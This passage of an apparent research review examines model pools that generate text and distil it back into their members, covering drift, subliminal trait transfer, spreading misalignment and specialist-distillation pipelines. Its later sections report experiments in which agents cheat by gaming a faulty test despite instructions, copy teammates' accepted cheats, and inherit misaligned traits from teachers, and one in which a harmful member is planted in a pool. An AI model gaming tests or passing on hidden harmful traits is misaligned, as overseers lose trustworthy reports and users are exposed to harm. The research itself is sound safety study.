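Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, used a more varied pool of eight base models from six organisations, each with 1 to 3 billion weights. In every round, the members continued short passages of human text. A program assembled 2,100 of the continuations, and every member trained once on all of them. Members restarted from their original weights each round, so only text carried over. In the basic version, each member supplied an eighth of the text.

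Over five rounds, the frequency of 20 common function words, such as "the", "of" and "and", fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words, and the average word grew from 6.2 to 7.3 characters. The text also became much harder for another model, GPT-2-large, to predict. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it would have to choose from, rose from 93 to 495 on text from seven of the members. By the fifth round, one member was writing passages such as "worthy grateful thankful held adopted possessed required needed necessary".

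No member fell into repetition. From the first round to the fifth, distinct four-word sequences made up at least 94% of all such sequences in every member's text. In the basic version, the lowest share among the members rose from 93.4% before training to 98.2%. The text was making less sense over the same period, so a researcher who tracked only this kind of diversity would have missed the decline.

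The cause was two penalties that Liu and Han had applied when the models generated text. The penalties make a model less likely to choose words it has already used in the same text, and function words are the ones a text repeats most. Each round of training then taught the members to use fewer function words, and the penalties reduced the number further. When Liu and Han removed the penalties, the frequency of function words started at 302 and rose to 339 after four rounds, but the members now repeated themselves. The average share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 97% to 77%, and a filter against repetitive text was rejecting about half of what they wrote.

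The finding that the members avoid repetition holds only for one way of sampling. More generally, a small, constant bias in how models write can compound over rounds. A collaborative loop has many sources of such bias, including its prompts, answer format and length limit. In Liu and Han's experiment, a 128-token limit cut off most texts, and the share that stopped mid-sentence rose from 88% to 98%.

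The drift slowed even without human text. Between rounds five and ten, the frequency of function words fell only from 78 to 74. The restarts probably contributed, since the new text had to shift the model away from its original weights again each time. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, found signs of this in one small model, OPT-125m, which trained on its own output for ten rounds and restarted each time. Random sampling alone should have left its training text with 33% of the original range of rare words, but 59% remained, apparently because the original weights had resupplied the difference.

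Le also compared models that restarted with models that continued training from their latest weights, as the single–multi evolution loop does. With 30% human text in every round, the loss on rare words levelled off in the models that restarted, but was higher and still rising after ten rounds in those that continued. Continuing also helped models keep new knowledge. In a test with 2,000 invented people and the cities where they lived, again with 30% human text, models that continued recalled 65% of the cities, compared with 19% for those that restarted. Liu and Han's results may therefore understate both the drift and the learning in a pool that continues from its latest weights.

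### One dominant member, or human text

Liu and Han then let one member write most of the text. They chose Phi-2, a Microsoft model, because its initial text differed most from the others', so any drift towards it should have been easy to see.

The researchers used an encoder, a model that turns texts into embeddings, and averaged the embeddings of 800 texts per member after each round. Each member's averages form a path. For each member in another version, they found the nearest point on that member's own path in the equal-share version. When Phi-2 wrote 90% of the text, the nearest point after five rounds was, on average, round 2.06. For a second equal-share run with different random choices, it was round 4.72, so the pool dominated by Phi-2 was about 2.7 rounds behind. In a repeat, it was 2.5 rounds behind.

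| Source of the training text | Function words per 1,000 after five rounds | Rounds behind the equal-share version |
|---|---|---|
| Eight members equally | 78 and 82 | – |
| Phi-2 writes 28% | 78 and 80 | 0.1 and 0.7 |
| Phi-2 writes 50% | 79 and 82 | 0.8 and 1.3 |
| Phi-2 writes 90% | 85 and 85 | 2.7 and 2.5 |
| SmolLM2 writes 50% | 79 and 79 | 0.1 and 0.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B writes 50% | 76 and 76 | Slightly ahead in both runs |
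| People write 25% | 100 | 1.5 |
| People write 50% | 119 | 2.4 |

(Two numbers in a cell come from two runs. In the last two rows, the members share the remaining places in the same proportions as when Phi-2 writes 50%.)

The delay looks much smaller in the text. The pool dominated by Phi-2 lost almost as many function words as the equal-share pools, although its text was only about as unpredictable as theirs was after three rounds. The half-human pool was about as far behind on the encoder's path but kept 119 function words per thousand. Two pools that both lag by about two and a half rounds can therefore produce quite different text.

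Surprisingly, the other members ended farther from Phi-2 when it was dominant, supplying 90% of the training text, than when all members supplied equal shares. Liu and Han suggest that restarting from the original weights kept Phi-2's influence from building up. They attribute the slowdown to Phi-2 moving less than half as far as usual when it trained mostly on its own text, so that it kept supplying the others with text from an early stage of the drift. When Qwen3-1.7B was dominant, neither it nor the rest of the pool slowed down. This explanation fits all the runs, but only three models were tested in the dominant role.

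Human text limited the drift without reversing it. The members moved 20% less when people wrote a quarter of the text, and 42% less when people wrote half, than they did when Phi-2 wrote half. In the half-human pool, the frequency of function words fell by 45 in the first round, then by 24, 13, 7 and 3, so it seemed to be settling at a little over half its starting value. An anchor has the same effect in the theoretical models. Each version with human text ran only once.

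### Why two encoders disagree about convergence

All eight members moved in nearly the same direction. Each member's direction had an average similarity of 0.97 to that of the other seven, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The members also became much more alike when measured with one encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, but not when measured with the main encoder, a version of DeBERTa-v3. The table gives average distances in thousandths for one equal-share run.

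| | DeBERTa-v3 | all-mpnet-base-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between members at the start | 7.7 | 100.6 |
| Distance between members after five rounds | 8.4 | 21.2 |
| Distance of members from their own start | 83.0 | 290.5 |

Only the ratios within each column can be compared across the two encoders, because their scales differ. After five rounds, the distance between members was a similar fraction of the distance they had moved, at 10% measured with DeBERTa-v3 and 7% with all-mpnet-base-v2. The initial distance between members was 9% of the later movement with DeBERTa-v3 but 35% with all-mpnet-base-v2.

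A likely reason is that the encoders learned to make different distinctions. all-mpnet-base-v2 learned to place texts with similar meanings close together and others far apart. The DeBERTa-v3 version learned to judge whether one statement follows from another, and that task doesn't require its average output to separate one base model's writing from another's. If the members hardly differed under this encoder initially, they had little room to converge. Liu and Han don't test this explanation.

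Both encoders also compare averages over hundreds of texts, so neither measures the question-by-question diversity that voting or debate relies on.

### How alike models are before the first round

Models from different developers tend to make the same mistakes, and they also share habits in open-ended writing. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) had three base models each complete 100 metaphors per topic after an opening line in the style of a helpful assistant.

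| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River (87%) | Thief (85%) | Thief (76%) |
| Doubt | Shadow (51%) | Shadow (30%) | Shadow (37%) |
| Language | Bridge (21%) | Bridge (56%) | Bridge (43%) |
| Hope | Light (33%) | Candle (29%) | Lighthouse (34%) |
| Nostalgia | Time machine (30%) | Blanket (31%) | Ghost (16%) |

All three models most often compare doubt to a shadow, and they also share a most common comparison for language. Their answers still vary a good deal. If one answer is drawn from each of two models, both compare doubt to a shadow in only 11 to 19% of cases. But a vote among many samples would select "shadow" for every model and for the pool as a whole, so one round of voting and training could remove most of the remaining variety.

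Fortier and colleagues also tested which answers a model learns easily. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 1,000 examples, including one new metaphor for each of the five topics. When that metaphor used the comparison the model already favoured, the comparison's share rose to between 48 and 92%. When it used the model's sixth most frequent comparison, the share reached only 1 to 12%. The model did not adopt comparisons with food, which it never made on its own. For time, it needed five to seven copies of the same example to adopt one.

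In the distillation step, members may therefore learn some joint answers better than others. If one member finds an unusual but correct solution, the others may need several examples before they adopt it, but they may adopt a common mistake after only one. However, the evidence comes from metaphors and a single base model, and a worked solution gives a student reasons that a metaphor lacks.

### Dividing a fixed amount of text among more members

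Adding more models to a group may not help much if they start out alike. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025, revised 2026), Hodel and West tested this by dividing the same amount of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of one small model. Each copy first trained on its own random part of a collection of Wikipedia articles. In every later round, the copies continued passages from those parts, and Hodel and West shuffled all the continuations and divided them equally among the copies. They measured perplexity (lower is better) on human text that no copy had trained on.

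The main measure averages this perplexity over all rounds so far. A single model did best for up to three rounds with OPT-125m and up to two with GPT-2. Over ten rounds, a group of four did best with both. The single model started well but deteriorated quickly, while the group of 16 started badly and then improved. In a 20-round run with OPT-125m, the best group size kept rising. With a larger model of 350 million weights, the single model deteriorated faster, and the best group size over ten rounds rose from four to 16.

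Hodel and West explain this with a quantity they call effective data quality. In words, it compares two distances:

distance from the training text to the truth − distance from the model to the truth.

If the result is clearly negative, the text is better than the model and training on it helps, while a clearly positive result means that training does harm. A single model training on its own output receives text no better than itself. A member of a divided pool also receives text from copies that saw other parts of the articles, and that text may contain something new to it. This is a hypothesis, since Hodel and West do not measure the two distances.

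The benefit could also come from each member training less. With 16 members, each trains on a sixteenth of the text for a sixteenth of the steps. If repeated training on generated text does harm, members that train less will degrade less, however similar they are. Hodel and West accept that smaller portions are part of the benefit but report that neither the amount of text nor the number of models fully accounts for the differences. The improvement in the pool of 16 supports them, because less harm alone would not make a member better. But more training might, since these members had little at the start.

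Their measure of diversity doesn't settle the matter either, because it doesn't capture whether the models give different answers. The measure, taken from ecology, is exp(−Σ w log w), where w is each model's share of the pool. With equal shares, it equals the number of models, so 16 nearly identical copies count as 16. In a further test, Hodel and West combined models from different families instead of dividing the text, and the single model's early advantage could then disappear. That fits an effect of differences between the models better than an effect of smaller portions of text.

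Some features of the procedure favoured the divided pools. The models wrote by beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so removes unusual ones. When they sampled at random instead, or when human text replaced 10% of the generated text, the single model benefited most and the gap narrowed, but the order of the results over time stayed much the same.

Hodel and West conclude that concentrating text in fewer models speeds up collapse, whereas Liu and Han found that concentrating it in one supplier can slow drift. These findings are compatible because the studies varied different things. Hodel and West changed the number of models and how much text each received. Liu and Han kept eight models, gave them all the same text and changed only its source. They also measured drift rather than performance, so the pool that drifted more slowly did not necessarily perform better.

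### What a test with filtering would need to measure

Le comes closest to testing a filter over many rounds, though with one model at a time. When Le kept only the half of OPT-125m's samples to which the model assigned the highest probability, the training text retained 5% of the original range of rare words after ten rounds. Keeping a random half retained 57%, about the same as using no filter. The probability filter uses the same score as the theory of sharpening. Favouring probable answers may raise accuracy on a mathematics problem, but in open-ended text it removed nearly all the rare words. Le did not test filters based on votes or task scores.

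A test of a collaborative loop would therefore have to track accuracy and range together. It could run the same pool in four versions, with equal amounts of training text in each:

- The members train on randomly chosen answers from the pool.
- They train on the answers that win a vote.
- They train on answers that match an answer key.
- Each member trains alone, on the majority answers among its own samples.

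Comparing random answers with voted ones would show what filtering adds, and comparing voting in the pool with voting alone would show what the other members add. Using the answer key would give an upper limit. Ten rounds would be a sensible minimum, since the decline in the longest run of *R-Zero* began only after the third round. Each round would need fresh questions, since a small fixed set can hide the collapse that majority rewards cause.

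The researchers would have to publish the results of every round, including how often the training answers were correct. For each member alone, they would need its accuracy and the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts. To measure diversity, they would record which questions each pair of members gets wrong and whether the two choose the same wrong answer. Encoders and word counts could reveal side effects such as the loss of function words. Running some pools from their original weights and others from their latest weights would separate the effect of new text from changes that build up in the weights.

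Such a test would also have to be large. Suppose accuracy is about 60% and the researchers want to detect a fall of two percentage points between rounds. With a separate sample of n questions in each round, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4/n), which is one point at n = 4,800. Using the same held-out questions in every round would reduce the number needed, but a test of 500 could easily miss the start of a decline. The researchers would also need several independent runs, since Liu and Han's two runs with Phi-2 at half the text differed by half a round.

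## Experiments on how hidden traits and bad habits spread

Counting words would have been enough to detect the loss of function words in Liu and Han's pool. Other traits that a member passes on may not be visible in its answers, and some are habits that the pool's rules reward.

### A preference that travels through numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported "subliminal learning", in which a model passes on a preference to another model through text that seems unrelated to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They instruct a teacher model to love cats, for example, and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program discards any reply that contains anything but numbers and separators. The student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies. After training,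 it names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

Harmful traits spread the same way. According to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, students became more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers after training on numbers from misaligned teachers, even though Cloud's group had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Cloud told the magazine that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at picking out the ones linked to a trait.

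The strength of the effect varies widely. In tests by Nief and colleagues, the share of replies that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% under the model's default instructions, but there was no effect for dolphins. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that students named owls as their favourite in 9% of answers when their teachers loved owls and in 0% when their teachers hated them. For the colour crimson, the figures were 65% and 3%.

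### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem, summarised in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). If the student and teacher start from the same weights, a sufficiently small training step towards the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's own training objective. This holds for any training text.

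A network with two weights, a and b, shows why. Its output on number tasks is a + b, and its preference for owls is a. The teacher and student both start with a = b = 0. Raising the teacher's a to 1 gives it a preference for owls and also changes its number output to 1. The student is then trained only to output 1 on number tasks. Both weights affect that output equally, so training moves them equally and stops at a = b = 0.5. The student's preference for owls has risen from 0 to 0.5, although its training data contained nothing about owls. If the preference for owls were a − b instead, the same training would leave the student's preference at 0.

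For larger networks, let Δ be the teacher's shift from the shared starting weights, and let the matrix J describe how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If training minimises squared error, a step of size η moves the student by ηJᵀJΔ, and the overlap of this movement with the teacher's shift is

Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

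which is never negative.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem holds only near the shared start and doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned, and real training takes many steps. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed whole training runs in a small image classifier. The teacher had learned to recognise handwritten digits and had three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The student trained on images of random noise to match only those three outputs, but came to recognise 55% of digits, where guessing would give 10%. Its updates were almost at right angles to the direction that would have improved digit recognition, but they pointed slightly towards it in 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each update that pointed that way, the student matched the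 extra outputs just as well but recognised only 10% of digits.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that telling a language model to love an animal works mostly like adding a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to its internal activity, and that the student model learns a similar vector. Different models represent the same concept with different vectors, which would explain why training on number lists rarely passes a trait from one model to a different one.

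### How fragile the effect is

The effect also depends on the training method. Most of these studies use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. A rank-8 correction to a 4,000-by-4,000 weight matrix, which has 16 million entries, needs only 64,000 numbers. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training. A pool of models that trains all of its members' weights may therefore be much less exposed, at least to traits that spread through numerical training data.

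The effect also depends on context. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of replies did so in only 12.9% when Nief and colleagues removed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. They conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable channel. But a trait that appears only under certain instructions is easy to miss when checking a model.

### Misalignment in ordinary text

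Pools mostly train on explanations and worked solutions, so the closest evidence comes from Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They made teachers misaligned by training them on harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice. The students started from the original model and learned from these teachers on harmless prompts. For supervised distillation on everyday prompts, another model first removed any misaligned answers.

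The original Llama 3.1 8B gave coherent but misaligned answers to 6.7% of the test questions, and the teachers gave such answers to 83.3%. The table shows the students' rates.

| Training method | Everyday prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised distillation | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Matching all the teacher's probabilities on its own text | 71.5% | 31.8% |

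On-policy distillation transferred more misalignment than supervised distillation on everyday prompts, even though the student wrote all the text and the teacher only scored its words. With another model, Qwen3-14B, Askin and colleagues also deleted misaligned answers from the student's text before each update. This removed 15 to 20% of the answers but did not reduce the transfer, so filtering the text is evidently not enough if the teacher's probabilities carry the trait.

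With on-policy distillation, everyday prompts moved students nearly four-fifths of the way from the original model's behavior to the teacher's, while mathematics problems moved them a little under a quarter of the way. That is mildly reassuring for loops that train on school mathematics, although a misalignment rate of 24.5% is still well above 6.7%. All these experiments used low-rank training.

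### Which pools are most exposed

The specialists in the single–multi evolution loop are variants of one base model, so they meet the condition of a shared starting point. Merging models or averaging their predictions also works best with such variants. The pools whose weights are easiest to combine may therefore also be the most exposed to hidden traits. This is an inference, because none of these studies alternated collaboration with distillation in a pool.

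Mixing architectures in a pool does not necessarily stop traits from spreading. Vo and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which a trait passed between different architectures through ordinary language, which is what members of a pool usually exchange. The study suggests that most earlier attempts at such transfer failed because they used numbers.

Mixing several teachers could dilute a trait. If only one of the three members in the two-weight example likes owls, and the students train on the members' average number output, each student's liking for owls ends at about 0.17 instead of 0.5. A router that sends most questions to the owl-liking member would undo the dilution. Vo and colleagues list dilution, interference and mutual reinforcement as open possibilities.

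Models that write all their own training text may still pick up traits from peers that judge them. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that traits can transfer through a judge's scores alone. The signal is weak, since the part of the scores that depends on the trait is ten to a hundred times smaller than the rest.

### Whether a trait fades over rounds

Vo and colleagues come closest to testing repeated distillation. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 short examples until the copies mentioned owls in every test answer. Each of these teachers wrote number lists to train a fresh copy of the original model, which then wrote lists to train the next copy, and so on for ten generations. Across three chains, owls appeared in 55.6% of answers after the first generation and 21.1% after the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. Vo and colleagues chose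 two of the three teachers because most of their output passed the number filter, so a typical chain might transmit less of the trait.

Without the default system prompt, students in the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but they still had the trait. Their internal activity was still shifted in the teachers' direction, and adding a student's own shift to the original model made that model mention owls in about 19% of answers, averaged over the three chains.

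In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, including flattery, contempt for people and misalignment, then repeatedly trained them on their own outputs. The traits mostly held steady or faded under supervised training that restarted from the original weights. In runs on free-form documents, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials, and the text generally became less coherent as it did.

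Traits grew reliably in a different design, where the model learned to prefer its latest answers to those of the original model and each round continued from the latest weights. When every round restarted, the growth mostly disappeared. This matters for pools because they normally continue from their latest weights. The peer-judged pool in *SPARTA ALIGNMENT* also learns from preferred and rejected answers, but both come from current members, so its traits may not grow in the same way. The single–multi loop falls between the two designs because it trains on supervised text but does not restart.

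### Cheating that spreads between agents

A bad habit can also spread openly. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents (models that carry out tasks with tools). Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade working around the tests and told agents to report an impossible task. Vaid counted code written to pass the faulty test as cheating.

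Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, which cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. With one accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

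A third of the team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had no example to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions which said that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated without it.

Rejecting cheats gave limited protection against further cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheat in the record also cheated. One likely reason is that a rejected entry still shows agents how to cheat. Models in a debate also read answers that the final vote will discard, so filtering the joint answer may come too late to stop a bad habit from spreading.

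Vaid then built networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Warnings from honest agents held the share at 12%. On a second problem, no agent cheated in 3,055 submissions, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

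All of this happened through what the agents read, while their weights stayed fixed. The habit was also short-lived. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time.

Distillation could remove that limit, because in a loop the accepted answers become the training text. Vaid leaves open whether distillation would make the habit permanent, but the collaboration step might at least add examples of the habit to that text. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that cheating can bias routing towards the agents that cheat, and can survive when a system combines several candidate answers. In The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14%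 did anyway*, the habit spread through a shared library that automatically stored every accepted proof, so agents that searched it for good technique found fraudulent proofs.

Removing the cheats before training may not be enough either. Askin and colleagues cite earlier work in which models became misaligned after learning to cheat, and filtering out the episodes of cheating did not prevent the misalignment.

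### A compromised member

No one intended to harm the pool in the cases so far, but Feng and colleagues warn that a pool with members from different contributors might include a malicious one. *Among Us* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by adding one deliberately harmful model to a pool of five specialists. Performance fell by an average of 7.12% on reasoning tasks and 7.94% on safety tasks.

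The damage depended on how much a single member could decide. Routing suffered most, with an average loss of 13.8%, since the router can hand a whole question to the harmful model. There was no overall loss when predictions were averaged. Some scores rose after the harmful model joined. The debate score on GSM8K, for instance, rose from 65.3% to 72.6% with one type of harmful model, so part of the variation probably has nothing to do with the model being harmful.

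Yang and colleagues tested two defences for routing and for methods in which models exchange text. In the first, the members help to identify and exclude suspicious peers or fall back on another member. In the second, an outside model scores each member's first answers and excludes the worst. On average, the defences restored performance to 95.3% of its original level. Without them, the same systems kept roughly 85%, by an unweighted average of the published scores, so the defences removed about two-thirds of the loss. The outside models did better than the members. Recovery was weakest on a test of whether models decline requests they should not fulfil, at 89% on average and about 75% in the worst case.

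These experiments cover only the collaboration step. If distillation followed, a harmful answer that got past the defences would also become training text for every other model. Excluding the model that wrote it from the next round would not remove what the others had already learned from it.

### Whether each round preserves alignment

Iterated distillation and amplification relies on each student staying as well aligned as the system it imitates. The experiments on hidden traits show that this is harder to verify, because a teacher can pass on traits through text that looks harmless. Testing the student helps only if the tests cover the right trait under the right instructions. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that students may pick up related traits, which a test for the teacher's exact trait can miss. However, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026)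 presents a method that detected and blocked subliminal transfer in tests with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without harming task performance.

Even rare failures add up if nothing repairs them. If a model had, say, a 2% chance per round of picking up a lasting flaw, its chance over ten rounds would be 18%. Askin and colleagues found one possible repair when they reversed their main experiment and trained misaligned students on an aligned teacher. All three training methods brought the students close to the original model's level, even though misaligned teachers had passed on only part of their misalignment. They suggest that the models' earlier safety training may explain the difference. In a pool of mostly aligned models, the joint answers might correct a misaligned member in the same way.

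The pull disappears if all the members shift together. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that agents became less safe even when they learned only from harmless tasks. Adding records of refused requests reduced the unsafe behaviour but made the agents refuse too often. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) argues that a society of agents cannot keep evolving, stay completely isolated and preserve its safety all at once. The experiments with repeated training don't establish this, since most traits in them held steady or faded, but they do support the paper's weaker claim that a closed loop can't be assumed to preserve safety.

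A frozen copy of the original model, used as an additional teacher in every round, might keep the members' alignment from drifting, much as a stable source anchors their accuracy in the theory of Wu and colleagues. But it could only pull them back towards the original model's standards, which may not cover situations that arise once the pool has become more capable.

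## What developers' reports show about such loops in practice

Several companies now train specialist models and distil them into one released model. Their technical reports describe running parts of the loop at a far larger scale than the experiments did, and Xiaomi has proposed joining the parts into a repeating cycle. But the models in these pipelines rarely answer questions together. Reinforcement learning on each specialist replaces the collaboration step, and most of the rewards depend on information from outside the models.

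### From specialists to a single student

In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled the long reasoning of a single teacher, a model from its R1 series, into the general model DeepSeek-V3 (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). A year later it used many teachers. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the company trained copies of one base model separately in mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general tool use, coding with tools and web search, among other tasks. It then trained the final model on text written by these specialists, which is supervised distillation. The final model performed only marginally below the specialists, and further reinforcement learning on mixed tasks effectively closed the gap.

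Xiaomi chose on-policy distillation for MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion weights. In the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), its researchers describe three stages. They first train a general model on example answers. They then train specialists, mostly by reward, for tasks such as mathematics, coding and web search. In the last stage, the student writes an answer, the specialist for that kind of task scores it, and each word y earns

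log(π(teacher, y)/π(student, y)) + α × outcome reward,

where π is the probability that a model gives to the word and the outcome reward depends on the whole answer. Suppose that a student working on the gem problem writes the mistaken minus sign after 2 × 140. If the student gave that sign a probability of 40% and the mathematics specialist gives it 10%, the first term is log(0.1/0.4), or −1.39. For an equals sign with probabilities of 50% and 80%, it is +0.47. Once the student matches the teacher everywhere, the first term is always zero, and only the outcome reward can take the student further.

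DeepSeek then made the same change in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), replacing the previous version's mixed reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation from more than ten teachers. The teachers differ in subject, and some also differ in how long they reason. DeepSeek's researchers compare the student's and teachers' probabilities over the whole vocabulary, because estimates based only on the word the student wrote were noisy and often made training unstable. *Micius-Flash* (2026), from November, has four specialists and uses a compromise that needs less computation. It compares probabilities for the teacher's 32 most probable words individually and groups the rest together.

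Some pipelines use teachers other than specialists. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a small model for personal devices that learns from the larger Muse Spark. Its developers found that this distillation consistently made later reinforcement learning more successful. For *GLM-5* (2026), the teachers are versions of the same model from earlier stages of training. The developers trained the model for one goal after another, which can erode earlier skills, so they used distillation at the end to recover them.

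In all these pipelines, the teachers don't learn from the student or from one another, whereas every model in the single–multi evolution loop's pool is also a student. Choosing a teacher is also simpler. Xiaomi's researchers assign each question to a specialist by its subject, so no model has to judge which one is right.

### How much the student gains

Xiaomi published the student's scores before and after distillation, along with those of the best teacher on each benchmark. On some benchmarks no specialist was better than the student itself, and the best teacher was then a frozen copy of the student. The table averages the scores by type of teacher. (It leaves out a telecom test that is also part of another benchmark.)

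| Best teacher | Benchmarks | Student before | Best teacher's score | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist trained by reward | 5 | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.1 |
| Specialist trained on example answers | 1 | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Frozen copy of the student | 5 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.3 |

The student gained 5.6 points where reinforcement learning had produced a better specialist, and almost nothing on average where it hadn't. The average in the last row includes changes ranging from a loss of 3.9 points in creative writing to a gain of 4.1 on difficult prompts. A frozen copy can't be expected to improve the student, because the two start with identical probabilities and the teacher's part of the reward is zero. But it can keep the student from drifting. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the frozen copy in Xiaomi's next model, MiMo-V2.5, as an anchor for this purpose, much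 like the stable source in the theory of Wu and colleagues.

The student's half-point lead over the reward-trained specialists is weak evidence that it learned more than they had. Xiaomi's researchers combine the teachers' scores with outcome rewards by default, and the student can learn things from those rewards that no specialist teaches. The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) also suggests that the teachers' performance limits how far a student can improve. OneReason's developers distilled specialists into three students that started at different levels. All three improved to near the teachers' level, but students rarely passed their teachers by much.

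*MOPD*, by Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Xiaomi and Peking University, comes closest to a controlled test of whether distillation is better than training one model on everything. It compares several methods on a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, starting each time from the same general version. Scores are averaged over mathematics, following instructions and repairing software, on a scale where 0 is the general version's performance and 1 is the specialists'. On-policy distillation scored 0.937, reinforcement learning on all three kinds of task at once 0.882, the better of two ways to merge the specialists' weights 0.857, and supervised distillation 0.824.

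The lead over joint reinforcement learning is small in ordinary percentage points: 0.2 in mathematics, 1.1 in following instructions and 1.6 in software. Ma and colleagues also report that the student levelled off after 25,000 to 30,000 examples in two of the domains, while joint training needed 150,000 to 180,000. But those counts exclude the specialists' training, and each specialist had already trained on at least 150,000 answers. The practical advantage may be more organisational, since separate teams can develop specialists in parallel and a failed run delays only one specialist.

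Song and Zheng note that good specialists don't automatically produce a student with all their strengths, and a better teacher can do harm. When Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger and stronger model, the student scored 48.6% in mathematics, compared with 50.0% before any distillation and 58.4% with the original specialist. With another version of the training formula, training broke down and the score fell below 1%. At the start, the larger model's word probabilities were about five times as far from the student's as the original specialist's were, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

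This result covers only one replacement teacher in one domain, but it suggests a problem for pools that mix model families. Models from different families may gain more from one another, but on-policy distillation seems to work best between closely related models. When the models are unrelated, training on the teacher's written answers may be safer.

### Whether the student becomes the next teacher

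The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* contains the clearest statement of a full loop. Under the heading "Iterative Co-Evolution", Xiaomi's researchers propose putting the distilled student back through specialised reinforcement learning to produce stronger specialists, which would then teach the next student. They call this "a self-reinforcing improvement cycle" and leave scaling it up to future work. Some knowledge already passes between generations of models, because in-house specialist models generated the example answers for the first stage of MiMo-V2-Flash.

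Ma and colleagues tried a second round on the smaller model. They trained new specialists in mathematics and instruction following from the distilled student, then distilled these specialists back into the student. This round did not include the software specialist. Each number for mathematics and instruction following in the table is an average over two benchmarks.

| Percentage correct | Mathematics | Following instructions | Repairing software |
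|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0 | 63.4 | 35.8 |
| Specialists, round 1 | 59.2 | 87.0 | 51.2 |
| Distilled student, round 1 | 58.4 | 85.9 | 50.4 |
| Specialists, round 2 | 59.9 | 88.6 | – |
| Distilled student, round 2 | 59.2 | 87.6 | 50.2 |

The cycle still produced gains in a second round, but they were much smaller. Mathematics scores rose by 8.4 points in the first round and by 0.8 in the second, which is about half a problem on a test of 60. Instruction-following scores rose by 22.4 points and then by 1.7. After two rounds, the student had roughly caught up with the first set of specialists.

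The second round also included more reinforcement learning, which alone might explain the better specialists. Ma and colleagues don't report a comparison with the original specialists trained for the same additional time without being merged into a shared student. If those specialists improved as much, merging would have been useful for producing one convenient model but would not have contributed to the gain in ability.

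Developers of other models have built parts of such a cycle. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), distillation comes in the middle of a series of reinforcement learning stages. The distilled model then trains on human preferences, long documents, programming contests and software repair. There is no second round of the cycle, because the model doesn't split into new specialists that teach another student.

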